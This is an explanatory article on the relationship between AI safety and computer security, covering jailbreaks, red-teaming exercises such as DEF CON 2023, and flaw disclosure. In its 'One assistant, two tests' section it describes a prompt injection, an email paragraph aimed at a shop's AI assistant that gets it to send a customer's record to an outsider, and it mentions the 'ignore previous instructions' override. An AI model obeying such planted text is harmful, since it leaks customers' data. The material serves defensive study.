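# How the AI safety and computer security communities work together, and the open standards bodies between them

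## Why AI safety and computer security grew up apart

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from harming people and the world, whether through accidents, design flaws or misuse, and with or without an attacker. Computer security is a much older field, concerned with protecting computers, networks and data from people who try to break in, tamper with things or shut them down. Its branch AI security protects AI systems, meaning the models, their training data, and the software and equipment around them.

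AI safety and computer security overlap heavily in subject matter. Both are concerned, for example, with a stranger tricking a company's chatbot into handing over customer records. For most of their history, though, people in the two fields have worked on different problems, with different methods and often with funding from different programmes. Since about 2024, industry consortia, open-source foundations and alliances have tried to join the work through shared guidance and tools, common ways of reporting flaws, and requirements that an auditor can check. Habit makes this harder, as does a real difference in how the two fields reason.

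### Four differences

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two fields along four dimensions: what the work protects, whether it assumes an adversary, whether it considers average or worst cases, and how governments and courts handle it.

Safety work protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from outsiders. Safety researchers typically worry about a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, a chatbot that produces abuse or falsehoods and, further off, an AI system that escapes human control. Security specialists usually divide their task into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does its job without anyone tampering with it) and availability (it keeps running). Extracting private records from a trained model breaks its confidentiality, and slipping corrupted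 examples into the training data breaks its integrity. Security specialists can call both failures without knowing what damage follows.

The two aims are connected in practice, since an attacker who takes over a car's steering can also crash it. Qi and colleagues therefore hold that security is often a precondition for safety. But the different starting points can lead people to judge the same event in opposite ways, as in the dispute over jailbreaks.

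A jailbreak is an input written to get a language model past its guardrails, the measures that make it refuse or filter certain requests. Researchers have shown many times that a model which normally refuses to explain how to build a bomb will answer when given the right jailbreak. Critics of this research reply that the answers are naive and impractical, so they put nobody in more danger. That is a safety judgement, because it depends on the harm. A security specialist can agree and still call the jailbreak a security failure, because the guardrail was a property the system was supposed to have and an attacker removed it. Qi and colleagues defend studying the guardrail in isolation because they expect models to grow more powerful, and the harm from a broken guardrail to grow with them.

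The critics' argument is less durable than the security view because it depends on models being little help to a would-be bomb-maker, and each more capable model weakens it. But the security view gives a developer with fifty known jailbreaks no way to decide which to fix first. To decide, someone has to consider the harm each jailbreak could cause.

Security work begins with a threat model, a written description of who might attack a system, with what abilities and for what purpose. Much safety work has not used one because it studies faults that need no attacker, such as those that arise when designers specify an objective badly or a system encounters a setting that differs from anything in its training data.

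Developers train language models on human ratings of their answers and filter the models' inputs and outputs. These measures reduce accidental harm, but attackers get around them easily, which explains some of the confusion about whether they "work". Qi and colleagues recommend judging the measures separately on each count. They cite a precedent in image recognition, where researchers found that a defence attackers had already beaten could still make a model more reliable on images with ordinary corruptions. The line between accidents and attacks is not always clear. In 2016 users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into offensive output, and people who do this out of curiosity or for amusement are neither ordinary users nor serious attackers.

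### One in a million

The deepest of the four differences is about probability. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it can cause every time.

Suppose one request in a million makes a model fail badly, and the failure depends only on the request's wording. A service that answers ten million requests a day will then see about ten failures a day. The safety team can estimate this rate from its logs, assess the harm the failures do, and look for the requests that cause them. If it finds and fixes enough of these to remove nine-tenths of the failures, the service will fail about once a day, which is a good result.

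An attacker who knows nothing about the system and sends a hundred ordinary-looking requests a second would have needed a little under three hours on average to find a failure before the repair, and would need about 28 hours after it. The attacker can then send the successful request a thousand times and cause a thousand failures, while a thousand ordinary requests would cause about 0.0001 on average. So the repair cut accidents by 90% but delayed the attacker only once, by roughly a day. Real attackers search far more cleverly than this. The figures assume that the wording alone determines the outcome; where chance or a human check also plays a part, the attacker won't succeed every time.

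The same contrast appears in the mathematics. A model has adjustable parameters, and a loss measures how badly it does on a given input. A safety team typically chooses the parameters that make the *average* loss small over the inputs that ordinary use produces. A security team wants the parameters that make the *largest* loss small over every input an attacker could send. Mathematicians call the second problem a minimax game because the developer tries to minimise the loss while the attacker tries to maximise it. It is usually much harder to solve, because the developer can sample ordinary inputs but cannot list all hostile ones.

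The two fields therefore have different standards of evidence. In a safety evaluation, a fall in harmful answers from 3% to 1% can count as progress. In security research, one successful attack that adapts to a defence is often enough to discredit it. Safety teams have lately borrowed red teaming, in which people or programs play the part of a system's adversaries, but Qi and colleagues note that developers then tend to collect the prompts the red team found and train the model to refuse them. This again treats attacks as a fixed sample rather than as the moves of an adversary who can adapt.

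Specialists disagree about whether safety or security risks are more stable. Qi and colleagues describe accidental risks as fairly stable once someone has identified them, and security risks as constantly changing. *Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the open-source software company Red Hat, says nearly the reverse. It describes a security vulnerability as static, because it is in the code or the model from the start, and a safety hazard as changing with society's views of what is harmful. Both accounts can be right, because attackers can develop new methods while the flaw stays the same, and the public's idea of an accident can change while the accident rate does not. A security team can therefore often close a case with a patch, while a safety team may find that it has to reopen a case it closed two years ago.

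### Separate rules, separate experts

Older industries have long governed safety and security separately. In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for flying them, while security means screening passengers, reinforcing cockpit doors and putting armed officers on board. Each has its own experts and budgets. Nuclear negotiators also kept the subjects separate, because the United States could share its safety techniques fairly freely, but details of its security arrangements might reveal its weak points. The same concern applies to any plan for sharing information about AI. The nuclear negotiators also had to spell out which subject they meant, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*) for both.

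Safety rules do not necessarily cover security. American makers of medical devices already worked under a safety framework, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues see a similar neglect of security in AI. They searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never referring to the security of AI. A word count is weak evidence, since a writer can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but they also found that such reports seldom treat attacks systematically.

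The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still treats safety and security separately in its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework lists them as two characteristics of trustworthy AI, refers readers to transport and healthcare for lessons on safety, and recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security.

Liability may divide along the same line. As Qi and colleagues read American law, a company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for harm that followed. If the company had used the best available guardrails and a user bypassed them, a court might decide that the user's act had broken the causal link. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks. Who writes the guidance therefore matters somewhat, because an accepted document on good practice would give courts a standard to measure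 a company against.

Staffing also keeps the fields apart. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that AI security calls for skills such as cryptography, network security and vulnerability management. Safety work draws on philosophy and cognitive science as well as computer science, and people with relevant experience have tended to work on the trust and privacy teams of social media companies. They recommend separate, parallel structures for the two under one risk-management function.

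### How the separation came about

Concern about AI safety developed from the mid-2000s around hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. It focused on what such a machine might do to humanity and hardly considered hackers. The term "AI safety" also covered a second group. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) distinguishes the long-term thinkers from safety engineers, who had for many years been assuring the safety of real autonomous systems.

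*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned the long-term concerns into a programme for ordinary machine-learning researchers. It deals with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Its five problems are unwanted side effects, systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives, supervision that takes too much time or money to do thoroughly, dangerous exploration while learning, and conditions that differ from those in training. Security appears near the end, in a list of related topics alongside privacy and fairness. A footnote there distinguishes "security", where a criminal fools somebody's face-recognition system, from "abuse", where a criminal trains a hacking system and uses it against others.

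Amodei and colleagues thought there was likely to be "fruitful intersection" with these topics, and they were in touch with people who worked on them. Their acknowledgements include Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of research on attacks against machine learning. But newcomers use a research agenda to decide what to work on, and this one pointed them towards accidents. Two years later, a lecture slide by Avin (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, equated AI safety with accident risk and AI security with malicious use. The slide used "security" for what the 2016 footnote had called abuse, which shows that the terms were already unsettled.

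Meanwhile, another group of machine-learning researchers had begun to study adversaries seriously. In 2014 researchers reported that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake are called adversarial examples, and many papers proposed defences against them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argued that this work had mostly failed to bring machine learning and security together.

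Gilmer and colleagues complained that the defence papers studied "abstract, toy games". In the standard game, the attacker receives an image that the model classifies correctly and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face that restriction. As a counter-example, they describe a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. This person can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues also noted that the new literature had few links to earlier security research on spam filters, malware detection and network intrusion, where attackers were real and researchers had to describe them realistically. The gap between the two communities therefore extended to the study of attacks, where researchers could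 publish for years without talking to anyone who had dealt with a real attacker.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, answered part of this criticism. DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme and gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA called such attacks an "acute safety challenge", so at least one funder of security work saw no firm boundary between safety and security. DARPA's *GARD* page criticises existing tests for using simple measures with doubtful relevance to security, and promises evaluation in realistic scenarios instead. Researchers in the programme, from organisations including IBM, Google and the non-profit MITRE, released a public testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a dataset of physical "patches" that fool object detectors. DefenseScoop (2024)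 reported that DARPA had passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's digital and AI office by March 2024.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research in computing, separated safety from security in a 2023 funding call. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* offered $20 million over two years for research on AI systems that stay safe in unexpected conditions. NSF asked for "appropriately pessimistic" test environments, which sounds close to security thinking, but its list of exclusions ends with "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". Funders often exclude a subject because another programme already pays for it, so the exclusion may not reflect a low opinion of security. Still, researchers could not use the grant to study accidents and attacks as one problem.

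The partners in the $20 million NSF programme, which left adversaries out, were two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended a $3,000 grant for an online workshop on security and safety, held in May 2021 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The workshop's organisers wanted to "bridge the gap of these two communities". They described security researchers as studying worst-case attacks and safety researchers as looking for constraints that a system must obey, such as a car never hitting a pedestrian. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop had already called for specialists in value alignment, fairness and security in 2019.

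The sums are not strictly comparable, because a workshop costs little to run. The event also had some lasting effect. ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* page lists Bo Li and Dawn Song among the organisers, and Xiangyu Qi, Prateek Mittal and others won the workshop's prizes and travel awards. Li, Song, Qi and Mittal all later helped write the 2024 comparison of the fields.

### Arguments over the words

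By 2024 specialists disagreed about which field contained the other. Some safety researchers counted attacks on AI as a safety problem, while at least one security writer treated AI safety as part of AI security. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf wanted to keep alignment, systems safety and security distinct. She has also objected to scoring harms the way security teams score flaws.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, proposed distinguishing the two by intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, even when inputs, goals or conditions are uncertain, and AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

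They explain the idea with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong in transit. The checksum is a safety measure, but it doesn't protect against Eve, who can change the message on purpose and compute a new checksum for the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only they hold. Both measures detect changed messages, but they come from different fields because checksums are designed to catch accidental errors and authentication codes to catch deliberate tampering.

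This distinction works well as a guide to choosing tools. It also separates cases that people confuse: a car may drive well but be easy to hack, and a medical system may keep its records secure but give biased advice. For this reason, Lin and colleagues object to the broad use of "safety" in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which includes preventing malicious use.

Intent is less useful for separating safety from security when an event has several causes. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot and uses the answer to hurt a third person, a definition based on intent treats all of it as a security matter. Qi and colleagues, who classify by what needs protecting, would call the broken guardrail a security failure and the injury a safety failure. A model that works against its own operators is even harder to classify. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety because there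 is no outside attacker, but an operator who wants to contain such a model has to think like a defender and assume the model will find the weakest point. It therefore seems better to define safety by the harm, whatever its cause, and to accept that some events belong to both fields.

The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that he had announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days after the announcement, he said in a statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on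 criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that the focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears among outside experts of a pivot from safety to national security. The critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI.

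"Security" in the new name mainly means national security, so the renaming was not a merger with computer security. Most of the dangers on Kyle's list come from people who use AI to do harm, which is a different problem from protecting AI systems against attack. Kyle did promise closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. He also acknowledged that risks might come "from the models themselves", a classic safety concern that the renamed institute still covers.

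### Measuring a gap between fields

All this evidence comes from documents and from people's accounts of their own fields. Looking at who writes papers with whom is more systematic. Roytburg and Miller (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* for AI safety and a different neighbouring field, AI ethics, whose researchers study issues such as discrimination and accountability in systems already in use.

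Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They picked out candidates using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check each one, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that were about safety. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

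In that network, 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The total is higher because a link between the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total. Within five links, a safety author could reach 16.9% of the possible partners in ethics, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields.

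The shortfall in reach is good evidence of a divide. The dependence on a few well-connected people is much weaker evidence. The figure was 52.9% even with random labels, so most of that concentration is normal for co-authorship networks. The labels are also unreliable, because 51% of the authors in the network had published work that matched both keyword lists. A division into two camps therefore fits only about half of them well. Roytburg and Miller accept that dividing the fields differently could change their figures. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to assign each of 69,290 conference papers to a single class, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Silva called the definitions given to the model the main design decision.

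For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and ethics. They had a language model score the 3,536 papers with full text available on how far each one engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with its own. The model classified 95.4% of them as disengaged. This figure may overstate the divide, since a technical paper on a narrow problem may have no reason to mention ethics.

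No published study appears to have made either measurement for AI safety and computer security, and existing datasets tend to be poorly suited to the task. Roytburg and Miller included a conference on secure machine learning but had no separate category for security, and Silva's definition of safety includes work on "securing" highly capable systems. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) instead surveyed the AI security literature and acknowledged that its sources may not fully cover safety and alignment.

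The limited evidence suggests that the two fields share topics but not methods. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of published safety research, found that adversarial attacks and defences formed one of the four main clusters of terms in the field. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reported a pilot check of ten alignment papers in which those on training with human feedback and those on the inner workings of models included no worst-case evaluation. A check of ten papers by one reader cannot establish a rate, but the result fits the contrast between average-case and worst-case reasoning. A larger study along the same lines would need few resources.

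### Three kinds of organisation

The venues for joint work in AI security are new. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a field that still lacks much of the institutional structure that other branches of security already have. The bodies now trying to provide it differ in who may join, who makes decisions and what they produce.

A formal standards organisation works through official representation and fixed voting rules. The best-known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has one member per country, usually the national standards body. Committees of experts draft a text, members comment, and a full draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This commonly takes about three years, which is slow for a field in which attackers change their methods monthly.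 Governments can cite the finished standard in law and auditors can certify against it, as they do with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation.

An industry consortium is a group of companies and other organisations that agree to work on a common problem under a charter. Members often pay fees, supply the staff who write the documents, and elect or appoint a steering committee. A consortium can publish guidance within months, but nobody has to follow it. The authors are often the engineers who run the systems it covers. However, the members choose the topics, and a company is unlikely to vote for a recommendation that its own products don't meet.

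An open-source foundation is a non-profit body that gives software projects a legal home. The Linux Foundation is the largest. A foundation typically holds a project's name, handles its money and sets rules of conduct, while the maintainers, who are responsible for accepting changes to the code, make the technical decisions. Companies pay for much of this and employ many of the contributors. The main product is working software that anyone may inspect, run and alter, so sceptics can test whether it does what its makers promise without having to trust them, though testing cannot settle whether the makers chose the right problem.

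These forms often overlap. Foundations host consortia, consortia release code, and a successful project can become a formal standard. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, was developed under the Linux Foundation and became an ISO standard in 2021, about a decade after its first release.

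## Red teaming: a security practice adopted by AI developers

AI developers adopted red teaming from computer security before most of the joint efforts on AI began. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems, and the practice later spread to other agencies and to companies.

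AI developers kept the name and the idea of attacking one's own product. They changed or dropped much of the rest.

### How a bank tests its defences

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a detailed procedure for red-team exercises at banks and other financial companies. An exercise begins with agreement on its scope. The bank lists its critical functions, normally no more than ten, and the computer systems behind them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the attackers such as reading confidential data or altering a record. These preparations can take six months.

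A specialist company then studies who might attack this bank and how those attackers work. The testers base their scenarios on that research and use the same methods against the bank's live systems. Where the law allows, they may also deceive staff by email, by phone or in person. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test and can stop it. The bank's defenders, the blue team, are not told, because the test also measures whether they notice the attack and how they respond. According to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*, the covert attack lasts at least 12 weeks under EU rules.

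Afterwards the red and blue teams each write a report, then replay the attack together and work out what would have stopped it. The bank then draws up a plan of repairs, but the exercise is not graded as a pass or fail.

How defenders respond is an important part of a red-team exercise. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described two exercises that it had run at the same time. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers took full control of both organisations' networks. A count of successful break-ins would have scored the two equally, but security staff at one isolated machines within minutes, while the other didn't know about the intrusion until CISA told it. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the testers used nearly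 identical methods on both, and the organisation that responded better was a water utility.

### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

In a typical AI exercise, testers type prompts into a language model to get answers that its developer wants to prevent, and somebody judges the answers. The best-known public example took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, and the three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

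The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of the tasks. Participants had to make a model get a sum wrong, invent a landmark, or assert that some group of people was less "valuable" than others. Only a few tasks resembled hacking. In one, the model held a hidden credit card number. In another, it played a systems administrator, and the participant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. The rules of that task forbade prompt injection (feeding a model text that overrides its operator's instructions), which a real intruder would probably have tried early on.

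The 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 that they thought were successful. Graders accepted 2,702 of these, or 42% (the slides give 45.39%, which does not match their own totals). ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates by task from the organisers' fuller 2024 analysis: 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography, 24% for calling a group less valuable and 20% for excusing human rights violations. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer. Qatar is not a significant producer, but a chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

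These rates do not show how often the chatbots failed, because participants chose which conversations to submit. About 15% of all conversations led to an accepted submission. Accounts also differ on how well role play worked. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted familiar role-playing tricks, while OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists role play among the successful strategies. Two of the companies that supplied models, Google and Cohere, also supplied authors for the analysis, though the authors describe their work as independent.

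The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) presented the event as proof that a cybersecurity practice could "successfully be adapted at scale" to AI. It also said the data should help researchers learn how well each company's protections had worked. This was difficult because the answers were not labeled with the supplier's name, and because some suppliers had provided research models with little safety training while others had provided whole products with extra filters.

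The organisers changed the format for 2024. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village conceded that a developer could dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, so it asked participants for sets of examples that showed a statistical tendency. A bank cannot dismiss a theft as a fluke, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers need to know how often an attack works.

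The table compares the ECB's procedure with an exercise in which people test a model through prompts.

| Step | Conventional cyber exercise | Typical AI exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Critical functions and the systems, staff and procedures behind them | Usually one model and a list of unwanted answers |
| Threat model | Research on who would attack this organisation | Often unstated |
| Imitation | Testers copy the methods of likely attackers | Testers use whatever wording works |
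| Defenders | Unaware of the test, which measures their response | Usually absent |
| Report | Accounts of both the attack and the response | Examples of bad answers, or success rates |
| Repair | An agreed plan covering people and technology | More training or filters, often with no complete fix |

The tools testers are given also limit what they can find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a bank that equips its testers with lockpicks. They can test the doors, but staff may grow suspicious if the testers then try to talk their way in. The DEF CON participants tested models through conversation, so they had little chance of finding flaws in the surrounding software.

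### The case for one discipline

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers will target whichever layer is weakest. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, therefore fails to imitate an attacker, and the paper considers such imitation the defining feature of red teaming. It adds that cyber red teams have already expanded their work to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices, and can do the same for AI.

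Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt the discipline of cyber red teams. They say an AI team should, before testing starts, write a threat model based on evidence about real attackers. It should also agree on rules of engagement with the system's owner, covering scope, legal protection for the testers, and how they will disclose what they find. Sinha and colleagues repeat a common criticism of jailbreak research, that it ignores easier routes to the same information, such as a web search. They also want better tools, since most open tools for attacking AI are research code that nobody regularly maintains, while cyber teams share maintained collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit.

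Cyber teams need to learn how models fail. They should repeat tests under varied conditions, because a model's behaviour is partly random. For some harms they need outside experts, such as psychologists for mental health or virologists for biological weapons. Testers who regularly read disturbing material also need protection and support. Cyber teams also have to get used to flaws that nobody can patch. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in image recognition for over a decade with little progress on fixing them. Security has a few precedents, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder and add other layers of defence.

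The evidence comes from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Six of the seven authors also helped write that review. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. All of them described attacks on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

This is good evidence that the two literatures are separate, but weaker evidence about what companies do. An academic who tests a model in a laboratory has no client to agree terms with, and the contrast between "all" and "none" is probably partly due to how the reviewers sorted the papers. Microsoft's red team, for example, works on both safety and security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on that team's experience, though it too identifies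 many open questions about how to run red teaming operations.

Opponents of a merger say that AI differs in kind from other software. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them, and fear that computer security's structures would hold back a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, and that parts that are safe individually can be vulnerable when combined. Their argument is convincing for attacks, but many of the failures at DEF CON could have occurred without an attacker. An ordinary customer can ask a question that assumes something false about Qatar or a medicine. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompt hacks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

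### One assistant, two tests

Suppose a furniture shop installs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends replies. A team testing for harmful replies writes 500 emails. Some are angry, some ask whether a cleaning product is safe to mix with bleach, and some falsely claim that the guarantee covers water damage. Reviewers find 12 bad replies, including several that accept the false claim. The shop changes the assistant's instructions, the team sends 500 new emails, and the number of bad replies falls to four.

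A security team first imagines an attacker, such as a fraudster who wants the home addresses of a shop's customers and has no password but can send email. The team adds an invented customer to the shop's records. Its goal, called the flag, is to get that customer's record delivered to an outside mailbox. A tester emails an ordinary question about delivery times, followed by a paragraph addressed to the shop's AI assistant. In that paragraph, the tester claims that the shop's auditors need this customer's order history and gives an address to send it to.

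If the attack works, the assistant sends one email containing the record and another giving a polite, accurate answer about delivery times. The reviewers in the other test would have marked the second email as good.

The shop could train the assistant to refuse such requests, but the tester would reword them. A more reliable fix is ordinary code outside the model that lets the assistant open only orders belonging to the sender's address and write only to the address on file. Even if the assistant is fooled, it then cannot send the record to a stranger. If the tester forges the customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer. This fits Sinha and colleagues' point that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts. A full exercise would also check whether anyone at the shop noticed the odd messages.

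The new code doesn't help the customer who wrongly believes that the guarantee covers water damage. The shop still needs the 500 emails to find that failure.

### Testing the decision to build

Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming before an organization buys an AI system. They see it as an exercise in critical thinking that was narrowed, first in cybersecurity and then in AI, to finding ways to break things. They want AI red teams to draw on the experience of computer security, including threat models and coordinated reporting of flaws. They also want the teams to include lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used, and to ask whether the system could work against people's interests even when nobody attacks it.

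They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the shop's red team would ask whether answering customers requires AI at all, and which customers might be worse off. During design, it would ask whether staff will trust the assistant too much to check its work. Later, it would examine outside software libraries, what happens when an update fails, and whether the replies get worse as the shop's products change. When the shop replaces the assistant, somebody has to find the customer data left in old backups. This is the "macro-level" work. A "micro-level" team would test the model itself, and the two teams would share their findings.

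*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* is a conceptual paper based on existing literature. It contains no new data, so it cannot show that a seven-stage exercise finds more problems than a cheaper one. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that security practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting. Cost is another difficulty, since the ECB expects a bank to undergo its conventional test only about once every three years because of the expense, and few organizations have a bank's budget.

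Their proposal would also broaden the meaning of "red teaming". Many organisations already ask whether a project is worth doing, and call this risk assessment or design review. The questions about the shop's customers are worth asking under any name, but if "red teaming" covers them as well as a covert attack, outsiders can learn even less from the term about what happened.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

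CISA uses "red teaming" for two different activities. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red-team assessment as a simulation of real malicious operations that tests how well an organisation detects and responds to them. *AI Red Teaming* defines AI red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation" and places it within the wider testing that engineers have long applied to software. An exercise can meet that definition without imitating any known attacker or involving any defenders.

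AI red teaming exercises have moved towards the targets of security testing. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in late 2024, over 350 participants tested four language models for biased stereotypes in an exercise run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that in the next round, over 80 participants tested AI applications for data leaks, a traditional security problem.

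The measurements have changed less. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest with Britain's AI Security Institute in which participants attacked AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Participants got every model to carry out every type of forbidden behaviour many times, and the organisers compared the models by the share of attacks that succeeded. That share helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't measure whether the furniture shop's staff would notice a theft.

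Conventional red teaming has become more uniform in Europe. An EU law on the financial sector's digital resilience provides for these tests at companies that the authorities select, and detailed technical standards followed in June 2025 (ECB, 2025). AI red teaming has no procedure that is as widely shared. After the 2024 convention, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* concluded that prompt-based testing and traditional red teaming need different settings and skills, and that neither can replace the other. Later practice mostly supports this, since testers in the two fields increasingly examine the same systems but still use different methods. A shop owner whose supplier advertises a "red-teamed" assistant therefore has to ask whether the tests included attempts to steal customer records through it.

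## Reporting flaws in AI systems: adapting the security disclosure process

The standard procedure for reporting flaws in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishes it once a fix is available or an agreed date arrives. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such reports since 1988, according to the *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. More recently, people in AI safety and computer security have tried to extend the procedure to AI.

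### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed picture can make a computer run an attacker's program. The flaw is in a free software library for displaying images, and forty companies have built it into their products. The researcher writes privately to the library's maintainers, explains the flaw and attaches a picture that triggers it. Security specialists call the researcher the finder and the maintainers the vendor, a term they use for whoever is responsible for the code, even if they sell nothing.

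The finder and the vendor agree on an embargo, typically a few months, during which neither publishes anything about the flaw. CERT/CC says the purpose is to reduce attackers' advantage while the vendor works on a fix, because a public warning without a fix can help attackers more than users.

If the maintainers don't answer, or don't know which companies use their library, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how this works at Idaho National Laboratory, whose disclosure team supports CISA. An analyst checks old cases and public lists to make sure the flaw is new, opens a case, and puts the finder in touch with the vendor. A coordinator can also warn other affected companies, here the forty that use the library, while the embargo lasts.

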